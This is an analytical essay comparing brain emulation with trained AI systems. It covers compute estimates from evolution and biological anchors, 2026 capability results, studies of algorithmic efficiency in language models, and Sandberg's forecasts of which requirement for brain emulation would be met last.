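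Evolution was also an inefficient way to find intelligence. Much of its selection went into traits like resistance to parasites, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom think that engineers could avoid a lot of this, but they can't say whether doing so would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 25 orders from 10³⁴ FLOP/s would leave 10⁹ FLOP/s, which any phone can manage, while a reduction of 5 would leave the requirement far out of reach. The estimate is therefore very little help in judging whether a cleverly designed rerun of evolution is feasible.

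Both arguments also assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Anyone who wonders about the question will still be living on a planet where it happened, so the existence of humans may not show that the process is easy. This is the observer-selection objection, and its force depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence:

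- The *Self-Indication Assumption* tells people to favour theories on which more observers exist. It makes easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, relative to hard evolution, as it was before. That would overwhelm almost any evidence from biology, which many people find hard to accept.
- The *Self-Sampling Assumption* tells people to reason as if they were a random member of the set of all observers. Every observer evolved somewhere, whether that is easy or hard, so one's own existence is no evidence either way.

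Someone who accepts only the Self-Sampling Assumption has to look for other evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use independently. Crows and elephants did too, though their common ancestors with humans are more recent. Observer selection guarantees only one successful lineage, so these other cases suggest that evolving a fairly clever animal from a primitive nervous system isn't very hard. They don't show how hard it was to evolve the first neurons, or to get from a crow's abilities to a person's.

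Intelligence probably required only a few hard steps, given how early it evolved on Earth. A hard step is one so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. If intelligence requires *n* of them, then on the rare planets where all of them happen in time, the chance that they finish within the first fraction *f* of the habitable period is *f*ⁿ. On Earth they took about 4.4 billion of 5.5 billion years, so *f* is 0.8. The chance of finishing that early is 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, with seven steps, and about 1 per cent with 20. The same model implies that at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged.

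Shulman and Bostrom conclude that observer selection weakens the evolutionary argument but doesn't refute it. Evolution shows that search alone can produce intelligence, so search is in principle a third route, but nobody knows how much computation it would take. Today's developers also start much further along than evolution did, because they use an architecture that people designed and text that people wrote.

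### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on when people could train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on society comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Her framework treats computing as a key bottleneck, according to a summary by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development. Evolution is one of the report's six reference points, or "anchors", each of which uses a biological quantity to estimate how much computing the training would take with the methods of 2020.

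The evolution anchor adds up the computing done by our ancestors' nervous systems, which Cotra put at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The lifetime anchor counts the computing done by one person's brain from birth to adulthood, and the genome anchor gives the trained network about as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Cotra gave most weight to the other three anchors, which assume a network that takes about as much computing to run as a brain. These three differ in how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A network that gets feedback after a second can learn from far more attempts than one that gets it after a year.

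Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the report but defended it as a way of setting limits on the date in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. The evolution anchor is useful mainly as an upper limit, and even that assumes Earth wasn't unusually lucky. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, review the objections to this anchor and offer an alternative based on thermodynamics.

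The lifetime anchor is the easiest to compare with real systems. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, then 10⁹ seconds of growing up (a generous allowance of nearly 32 years) take 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra's median for this anchor was much higher, at about 10²⁸ FLOP, and she gave the anchor a weight of only 5 per cent, according to the French AI safety centre CeSIA. One reason for a higher estimate is that the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

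The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026 was still the one for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 500 times the simple figure for a childhood. Developers have probably done larger runs without publishing the details. Epoch says the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

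The comparison suggests that, whatever Grok 4 lacked, its training used at least as much computation as a brain performs during childhood. Even at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, a childhood would take only 10²⁶ FLOP. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, which he thought the brain's performance was unlikely to require, it would take 10³⁰ FLOP, or 2,000 times as much as Grok 4's training.

Training also takes much less computing than simulation. The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 would run the roadmap's spiking network, at the corrected figure of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, for about 19 months of simulated time, or the compartment model for about 14 hours.

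A child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and no child learns dozens of languages along with law and medicine, so the factor of 500 doesn't mean that Grok 4 should have been 500 times as capable as a person, or that xAI wasted most of the computing. More computing also doesn't guarantee a better system. Grok 4's developers pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates the computing from a model's benchmark scores, so those estimates can't be used as evidence that computing produces high scores.

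### Where do trained systems stand?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. A day later, two organisations behind the proof-checking software Lean certified the proof, which is about 17 million lines long, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

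Alpöge chose the approach, which adapts a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he credits Claude with crucial steps and admits he isn't yet an expert in those parts. Claude therefore didn't choose and solve the problem alone, but its contribution went well beyond what a capable adult could do.

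Trained systems have also improved at unfamiliar tasks. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into new environments without instructions, and the system must work out the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's standard software, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It scored 99.9 per cent with software that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The lower figure is fairer for comparing models, but the gap between the two shows how much a system's abilities can depend on the program around it.

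Ordinary office work has turned out to be harder. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would judge a colleague's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. In November Epoch repeated the test with six newer models, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Hong and colleagues think ordinary benchmarks overstate what AI systems can do because they tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train for the test.

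Very capable AI systems can still have odd weaknesses. According to TheZvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble inferring what the user wanted.

People disagree about whether this amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with roughly human-level abilities. In September Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought "we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society pointed out that neither specified a definition or a test.

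After the Riemann proof, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that this was a strange kind of superintelligence, since it couldn't drive a car in all conditions or match an eight-year-old's physical skills (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). Ethan Mollick takes a position in between, calling Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. By AGI he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, a definition that he notes leaves out most jobs.

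Epoch's test is probably the most relevant of these results to human-level intelligence, and it suggests that trained systems haven't reached that level yet, though one organisation's tasks are a small sample. Even if no trained system has reached it, that doesn't establish the premise that no third route exists, because the premise is about what training *can* do. Trained systems have already come much closer than any brain simulation.

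The argument's conclusion has survived in a loose sense, because these systems needed far more hardware than anyone had in 1998. But in the original argument, the hardware made up for ignorance of the brain by simulating its details, which trained systems don't do.

### What AI took from neuroscience

Artificial neural networks began as a theory of the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a very simple point neuron, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a network of such units that could learn. Convolution also has biological roots. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at one position, and others that respond to it over a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in the neocognitron, an artificial network that was a forerunner of modern image-recognition networks.

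Reinforcement learning owes more to the psychology of animal learning than to studies of neurons, but it later influenced the study of the brain. In the 1990s researchers recognised that some dopamine-releasing neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it received, a quantity that Sutton's learning algorithms already used.

Other essential parts of today's systems did not come from the study of the brain. Calculating an exact correction for every connection is a mathematical technique, and researchers still disagree about whether the brain does anything similar. Engineers at Google developed the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, in 2017 while working on translation.

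AI borrowed a few broad principles about the brain, most of them decades old, which fall far short of the knowledge needed to model even a fly's brain. Bostrom allowed for this in his 2014 article and thought that perhaps only a few more such principles remained to be found.

Systems trained on a suitable task can still come to resemble the brain in some ways. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects could predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's higher visual areas without having been trained on recordings from those neurons. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that language models could account for nearly all of the predictable variation in some brain scans of people reading sentences.

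The second result may be weaker than it sounds. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed some of the same data in 2024 and found that simple features, such as the length and position of a sentence, accounted for much of the match. The method also fits a separate formula to predict the brain's activity from the model's, which can hide large differences in how the two work. Training the fly models produced different mechanisms for the same job even though the wiring was fixed, so a language model need not work as a brain does.

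### Learning from little data

The best argument for a better theory of the brain is that people learn from much less data than AI systems do. LeCun said most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of training data and still lack a car that can drive itself anywhere. One reader fairly objected that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. But at 16 waking hours a day, 17 years is about 100,000 hours, and a billion hours is 10,000 times as many.

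The difference is even larger for language. A child probably hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion words and word fragments, at least 150,000 times as many.

Evolution might seem to explain this, because a child inherits the results of a very long search. But if Kurzweil's estimate of the genome's size is right, it has no room for a vast store of experience. What it could hold is a good starting layout and good learning rules, which is exactly what a theory of the brain would describe. (Children also get sights, sounds and the chance to experiment, so a count of words understates their data.)

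Sutton's side can reasonably reply that a developer has to train a system only once and can then run many copies of it, so inefficient learning matters little where data are plentiful. Once trained, the system may also pick up new tasks quickly. ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability, and Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it was not explicitly trained for.

The reply is weakest for work where data are scarce and feedback is slow, such as running a company for ten years or planning a long series of experiments. Nobody can collect a trillion examples of such work. A system might still manage by applying what it has learned elsewhere, as people do. If it can't, its makers will need a learning method that requires fewer examples. They could look for one in the brain, but engineers sometimes find better methods without studying it, as they did with the transformer.

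## How much computing does a better idea save?

The transformer outperforms the networks it replaced and needs far less computing to match their performance. Savings like this show how much hardware an idea can replace. The argument about brain simulation assumes that such a trade is possible. Nobody has measured how much computing better ideas save in whole-brain models, but several teams have tried to measure it for language models.

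### Holding performance fixed

One method has higher algorithmic efficiency than another if it needs less computing to reach the same level of performance. If an old method takes 10²¹ FLOP of training to reach a given score and a new one takes 10²⁰, the new method is ten times as efficient.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predict text. Few of the models had exactly the same score, so the researchers fitted a formula for the prediction error *L*:

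*L* = *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues represented better methods by letting *N* and *D* count for more each year, as if later models were larger and trained on more text than they really were. The computing needed for training is proportional to *N* times *D*, so the two savings multiply. If the effective values of *N* and *D* each doubled every 16 months, the effective amount of computing would double every 8. Ho and colleagues estimated that it doubles about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14, so the computing needed for the same performance falls by a factor of roughly 3 each year.

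Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and a broader measure of performance. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability, *C*, and related it to the training computation *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability extra computing adds, and *b* is the quality of the method. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, is an average from comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e¹·⁷⁷ is about 6, so the computing needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

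The range around that figure is 1 to 50, mostly because *k* is so uncertain. Each of Meta's three families contained only four usable models. The Llama 2 family gives a *k* of 0.20 and a fourfold saving per year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a twentyfold saving. A lower *k* means that extra computing adds less capability, so better methods must explain more of the progress.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. It covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several benchmark scores, the author identified the models that reached it with less computing than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the falling requirement. The median reduction was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was about 60-fold.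 Overall, he expected a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

### Why the estimates disagree

MIRI's figure measures catch-up, or how quickly the computation needed to reach a score falls once somebody has reached it. Catch-up can be fast because a small model can learn from a large one's outputs, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of its training computation. That 33-fold saving was possible only because somebody had already trained the larger model, and these estimates usually leave out the computation used to train it.

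The studies also cover different periods and stages of training. The 2024 study stops in 2023 and includes only the first stage, while the later ones include some of the gains from teaching models to reason at length before answering.

All the estimates also rest on thin data, because developers often don't disclose how much computing they used. MIRI's estimates of the yearly saving ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, depending on the score. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2025 benchmark paper, took this spread as a sign the method was unreliable. He also objected that the result depended on two unusually inefficient models, but withdrew that objection when the author removed both and still got 44-fold a year. The two then made similar predictions that the computing needed for one particular score would fall about 13-fold in a year.

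The statistical formula in the 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could badly distort the estimate, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, who led both studies, calls that objection potentially devastating. His best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, though he says this guess could easily change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year.

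### Do ideas replace hardware or need it?

Describing efficiency gains with a single yearly rate suggests that a better idea saves everyone the same share of computing. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats these gains as equivalent to owning more machines. Ideas and hardware would then be substitutes, since more of one makes up for less of the other. They are complements if each is worth more to someone with plenty of the other.

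Suppose idea A makes training runs of any size ten times as efficient, while idea B doesn't help small runs but helps more as runs get larger. The table shows how much computing the old method would need to match the results of each.

| Training budget (FLOP) | Old method's equivalent of A | Old method's equivalent of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁸ |
| 10²¹ | 10²² | 10²² |
| 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |

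A developer with 10¹⁸ FLOP can use idea A in place of a machine ten times as large, but gains nothing from idea B. A developer with 10²⁴ FLOP would much rather have B, because it achieves with that amount of computing what used to take 10²⁶ FLOP. B also makes additional hardware more valuable, since buying ten times as much now has the same effect as buying about 22 times as much would have had with the old method.

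Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for both kinds of idea. They calculated that the 2024 study implied a total saving of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. To find out where it came from, they removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing it needed. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. The savings also overlapped. Combining everything they tested, including the switch to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7 times.

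They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time, and trained both at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimated that the switch to early transformers reduced the computing needed by a factor of 352.

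A second idea that depends on scale concerns how to divide additional computing between a larger model and more training data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended enlarging the model faster than the data, and in 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that both should grow at the same rate. This correction hardly matters for small models, but by 2023 it reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 3.7. Everything else in the reconstruction contributed a further factor of 2.6, bringing the total to 3,360. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the two ideas that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of the saving.

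If this is right, some of what looks like a steady flow of ideas comes from building bigger machines. If a developer adopted idea B and then raised the budget from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP, the saving would grow from 10-fold to 100-fold without another idea. Steven Byrnes makes this objection to the 2024 estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The measured gain also depends on the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, as budgets grow, the efficiency of one improved type of transformer rises by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers.

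The weak point is that the main conclusion extrapolates from LSTM experiments that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to runs 100,000 times larger. Ho adds that this explanation can't account for recent improvements in models, which came without much growth in training computation. He thinks better data is a more likely cause.

Patel and Han (2026) tested the role of data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models with different combinations of methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 1.57 a year, or roughly 15 over six years, which is again much less than the product of the two factors. Big networks had tended to break down during training, and Patel and Han think the new designs were valuable mainly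 because they made larger amounts of computing usable, which would make them a complement to hardware.

Evidence from released models fits this picture only partly. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025. Methods that spread through the whole industry cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.5, while the computing behind the best-scoring models grew about 5,000-fold and explained 80 to 90 per cent of their performance. But among the major developers, the computing needed for a modest score fell 50-fold. Better ideas therefore reduced the computing needed to match existing models much more than they reduced the computing needed to surpass them. The analysis can't show whether methods help more at larger scales, because its formula assumes that they help equally at every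 scale.

### A gap of a thousand

The two classic estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 1,000. At the rates estimated for language models, better methods would take about 2.5 to 15 years to reduce the computing needed by the same factor.

| Estimate | Saving per year | Years to save a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57 times | 15.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 2.1 times | 9.3 |
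| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 3.9 |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 2.5 |

These figures describe the computing needed to *train* a language model, while the estimates for the brain describe the computing needed to *run* one. The cost of running language models has also fallen quickly. Byrnes cites an estimate that it falls by a factor of about 3 each year, and attributes most of the drop to distillation. Something similar to distillation might work for brains, but it would require a working detailed model to learn from, and nobody has one.

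Developers of language models can also change the architecture, while anyone emulating a brain has to keep the brain's. The largest saving in computing that Gundlach and colleagues found came from replacing the old architecture.

The rate at which algorithms improve also varies widely between fields. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues reviews progress in linear programming, which finds the best plan under fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. Between about 2001 and 2020, thanks to better algorithms alone, computers could solve the basic version 9 times as fast and a harder version 50 times as fast. At those rates, a 1,000-fold saving would take about 60 years for the basic version and 34 for the harder one. A survey of more than 100 families of algorithms found that many had hardly improved.

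Brain modelling has had at least one large saving of its own. Between 2020 and 2023, the number of parameters needed to imitate a simulated rat neuron fell a thousandfold. But that was a single cell, and the researchers could check every millisecond of the imitation's output against the original simulation. Nobody can yet check a model of the human cortex this way, so a team that simplified one wouldn't know whether it had saved computing or removed something the model needed.

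### Theory or trial and error?

Many of the ideas that saved computing in machine learning came from trial and error rather than from understanding, which replaces hardware in the original argument. For example, developers filter training text with programs trained on experimental results to identify the kinds of text that improve a model. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data explains most of the gains, although he thinks changes to the algorithms have begun to matter more.

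Even ideas that sound like theory took a lot of testing. The transformer's designers had good reason to expect a saving, because the transformer can process all the words of a text at once during training, but researchers had to train networks of different sizes to learn how its advantage grows. Finding the simple rule that models and data should grow together took a series of very expensive training runs, which Byrnes suggests is one reason the earlier mistake lasted two years.

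A University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing to develop and validate. Small tests can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Gundlach and colleagues warn that an idea can also look useless in a small test but be useful in a large one.

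Searching for ideas in this way can still save more computing than it uses. Suppose it takes 100 test runs of 10²² FLOP each to find an idea that saves 90 per cent of the computing. The search uses 10²⁴ FLOP. The idea saves nine times that amount on a run that would otherwise take 10²⁵ FLOP, but on a run that would otherwise take 10²³, the search uses about eleven times as much as the idea saves.

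Hardware might also produce ideas more directly, by running AI systems that do the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a set of complementary tasks, so doing one very well doesn't make up for neglecting another. If AI can do a share *α* of the tasks and people have to do the rest, unlimited computing multiplies research output by at most (1 − *α*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*)), where *σ* measures how easily one task can replace another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for *σ*, the limit is about 6 when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 when it can do nine-tenths. The model leaves out the computing that experiments need, and including it could lower these limits considerably.

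Brain models would require a great deal of this omitted computing. At LineShine's benchmark speed, a compartment model of a human brain would take about three days to simulate one minute. Testing 1,000 possible simplifications for a minute each would occupy the machine for more than eight years. Researchers could do most of the tests on a model the size of a mouse brain, which needs about a thousandth of the computing, but they might miss a simplification that works only in a larger brain.

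## Which requirement would be met last, and what would follow?

Slow tests of this kind could delay a brain emulation until long after someone has built the hardware for it. An emulation needs enough computing power, a scan of a brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Whichever of these comes last determines when emulation becomes possible, and affects how many copies people could run at the start and how much warning everyone else would get.

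### The forecasts of 1998

Bostrom assumed that computers would keep doubling in speed every 12 to 18 months. He therefore expected the fastest supercomputer to reach his lower hardware estimate, 10¹⁴ operations a second, between 2004 and 2008, and his higher one, 10¹⁷, between 2015 and 2024. Blue Gene/L passed the first mark in 2005 and the American supercomputer Summit passed the second in 2018, both within the periods he forecast. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s. A $1,999 graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2025 can do about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is his figure for matching the brain.

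Bostrom called 2012, his date for the neuroscience, a "wild guess". He was guessing only that people might by then know the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them. He was hopeful because the cortex seemed flexible. When researchers redirected visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that area became sensitive to visual features, and people who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one general mechanism accounts for most of what the cortex does, there may be few principles to find.

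Nobody had worked out the brain's learning rules by 2012, and nobody has since. Bostrom thought AI would need those rules because backpropagation, the method that now trains language models, worked badly at the time beyond a few thousand neurons. He was right about when the hardware would arrive but wrong about the neuroscience, and the AI that followed was built without the brain's learning rules.

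### The roadmap's dates

Sandberg and Bostrom calculated the earliest year in which a given sum would buy enough computing power to run each kind of model in real time. In each pair of dates below, the first is based on computing power per dollar growing tenfold every 3.7 years, as it had for supercomputers. The second is based on tenfold growth every 6.4 years, the trend for ordinary computers.

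| Smallest part | With $1 million | With $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Population of neurons | 2008 or 2023 | Already possible in 2008 |
| Spiking neuron | 2019 or 2042 | 2008 or 2023 |
| Compartment | 2033 or 2068 | 2022 or 2049 |
| Metabolites | 2044 or 2087 | 2033 or 2068 |
| Proteins | 2048 or 2093 | 2037 or 2074 |
| Single molecule | 2111 or 2201 | 2100 or 2182 |

The faster trend was too optimistic. The first supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the TOP500 benchmark, the roadmap's printed figure for a spiking network, was Frontier in 2022. It cost about $600 million, so the later of the two billion-dollar dates was nearly right. At the price of Nvidia's 2025 card, the same speed would cost about $20 million in cards alone, 20 times the million dollars that the faster trend said would be enough by 2019. A billion dollars' worth of those cards would do about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second,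 which is 200 times too few for a compartment model. If prices now follow the slower trend, the billion-dollar compartment model becomes possible around 2040. (These are peak speeds, which a brain simulation wouldn't get near.)

For small brains, sufficient computing power arrived first, and the measurements and the rules are still missing. By the roadmap's figures, a million dollars would buy enough computing for a compartment model of a honeybee's brain in 2003 or 2017, 30 to 51 years earlier than for a human's. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate. Eighteen years later, no one has emulated a bee or a worm.

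### What money can speed up

In the table, spending a thousand times more money makes the hardware available 11 or 19 years earlier. Money can also buy more microscopes, but Sandberg and Bostrom thought neuroscience would be "less responsive to investment", and they noted that it also gets less help from other industries. Gamers and businesses pay for faster computers whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain, but hardly anyone outside emulation needs a way to read a neuron's properties from a picture of it.

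In *Why early singularities are softer*, which is about AI rather than neuroscience, Sandberg (2010) gives a reason why research is hard to speed up. He thought 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten, because experiments take time and researchers need the results of one before planning the next. The Human Brain Project, with its billion euros, fits this view. Still, part of what emulators lack is a large number of measurements, such as how each type of synapse changes with use, and more laboratories could make these faster. Extra money would therefore probably advance component understanding more than functional understanding.

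Even at Schons' optimistic price of more than $120 billion, scanning a human brain would cost far more than the computer. About 250,000 Nvidia cards, costing $500 million in total, would have enough memory for the roadmap's spiking network. The scan would cost as much as Anthropic spends on computing in about three years, at the rate Epoch AI estimates for the third quarter of 2026. The AI industry could afford that, but it has little reason to pay for a scan because investors are already funding trained AI, which doesn't need one.

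### Sandberg's model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned guesses about all these requirements into a range of dates. A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each unknown, works out the result, and repeats this many times. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios, each built as follows:

1. He drew the level at which scale separation occurs, from a bell curve centred on compartment models with a standard deviation of one level. This determines how much computing an emulation needs.
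2. He drew a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion, with every tenfold range equally likely.
3. He drew a curve for the future price of computing. Each curve came from fitting an S-shape to a random sample of historical data, so improvement eventually levels off.
4. He drew a year within the next three decades for serious work to begin, then added a time for scanning (about ten years on average) and a much more uncertain time for neuroscience (with a standard deviation of 30 years).

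The emulation arrives when the computer, the scan and the neuroscience are all ready. Suppose it uses a compartment model, which needs 10²² operations a second, and the budget is $100 million. Each dollar must buy 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the scan is ready in 2042, the neuroscience in 2055, and computing reaches that price in 2060, computing comes last and the emulation arrives in 2060.

If a model of spiking neurons were detailed enough, emulating a brain would take only 10¹⁸ operations a second. The hardware would then be ready long before the neuroscience, which would hold up the emulation until 2055. If a dollar bought 10¹³ operations a second by then, a million dollars of hardware could run ten emulations at once.

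Sandberg tried three ways of projecting the price of computing. The dates cover only the scenarios in which an emulation arrives at all.

| Price projection | Median date | Middle half of dates | What comes last | Scenarios where hardware never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, data published in 2006 | 2064 | 2053–2080 | Computing 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% | 20% |
| S-curve, data published in 2001 | 2059 | 2047–2074 | Neuroscience 51%, computing 32%, scanning 17% | 51% |
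| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Usually computing | None |

Sandberg asked readers to take the predictions with "a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses. Switching from one set of old price data to another changed the most common bottleneck from computing to neuroscience, so the model doesn't reliably show which requirement will be met last. He also had no data on how long the neuroscience would take, and he assumed that the problem has a solution.

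Some of the hardware curves are physically impossible. The model's 90 per cent range for 2100 extends to 3 × 10⁵² operations a second per dollar. Sandberg cites a limit of about 10⁴⁰ operations a second for each kilogram of a computer that stores its bits in single atoms, so a dollar would have to buy three trillion kilograms of computer. In the most extreme tenth of cases, a million dollars buys enough computing power to run at least 10¹⁶ emulations on the day the first one works. Those cases probably depend on these impossible curves, and Sandberg wasn't sure how seriously to take them.

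### If computing comes last

If computing power is the last requirement met, the people who build the first human brain emulation will barely be able to afford to run it. They would probably have emulated smaller animals first, so everyone could watch the work progress from mice to monkeys and prepare for a human emulation. Whoever paid for the largest computer would have a lot of control over the timing.

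The first emulation would cost far more to run than a human worker is paid. The roadmap's spiking network needs 8 petabytes of memory, about the combined memory of the original Colossus's 100,000 processors. If each processor rents for $2 an hour, the emulation costs $200,000 an hour to run. To compete with someone paid $50 an hour, its cost would have to fall 4,000-fold, which would take about 23 years on the roadmap's slower trend. Electricity could also be a problem, because in some of Sandberg's scenarios the first emulation uses more than the whole world now produces.

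If computing power came last, the number of emulations could grow only as fast as people built or improved computers. Sandberg thought that if scanning came last, a few scanned brains might become the templates for a great many emulations.

### If understanding comes last

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. The same could happen with emulations. Suppose a project can afford the hardware for exactly one emulation today, but the neuroscience takes another 20 years. If computing per dollar grows tenfold every 6.4 years, the same budget will by then run about 1,300 copies.

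Alternatively, the project could run fewer copies at higher speed, up to a point. Signals take at least a millisecond to cross a real brain, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a computer running an emulation at normal speed could be spread across a small country. At a thousand times normal speed, the processors would have to be within 300 metres of each other.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, applied this reasoning to AI in general. Moravec and others had argued that cheap hardware as powerful as a brain would lead to human-level AI within about two decades, and therefore before 2060. Critics such as the philosopher David Chalmers usually replied that having fast hardware doesn't mean anyone knows how to write the software. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right.

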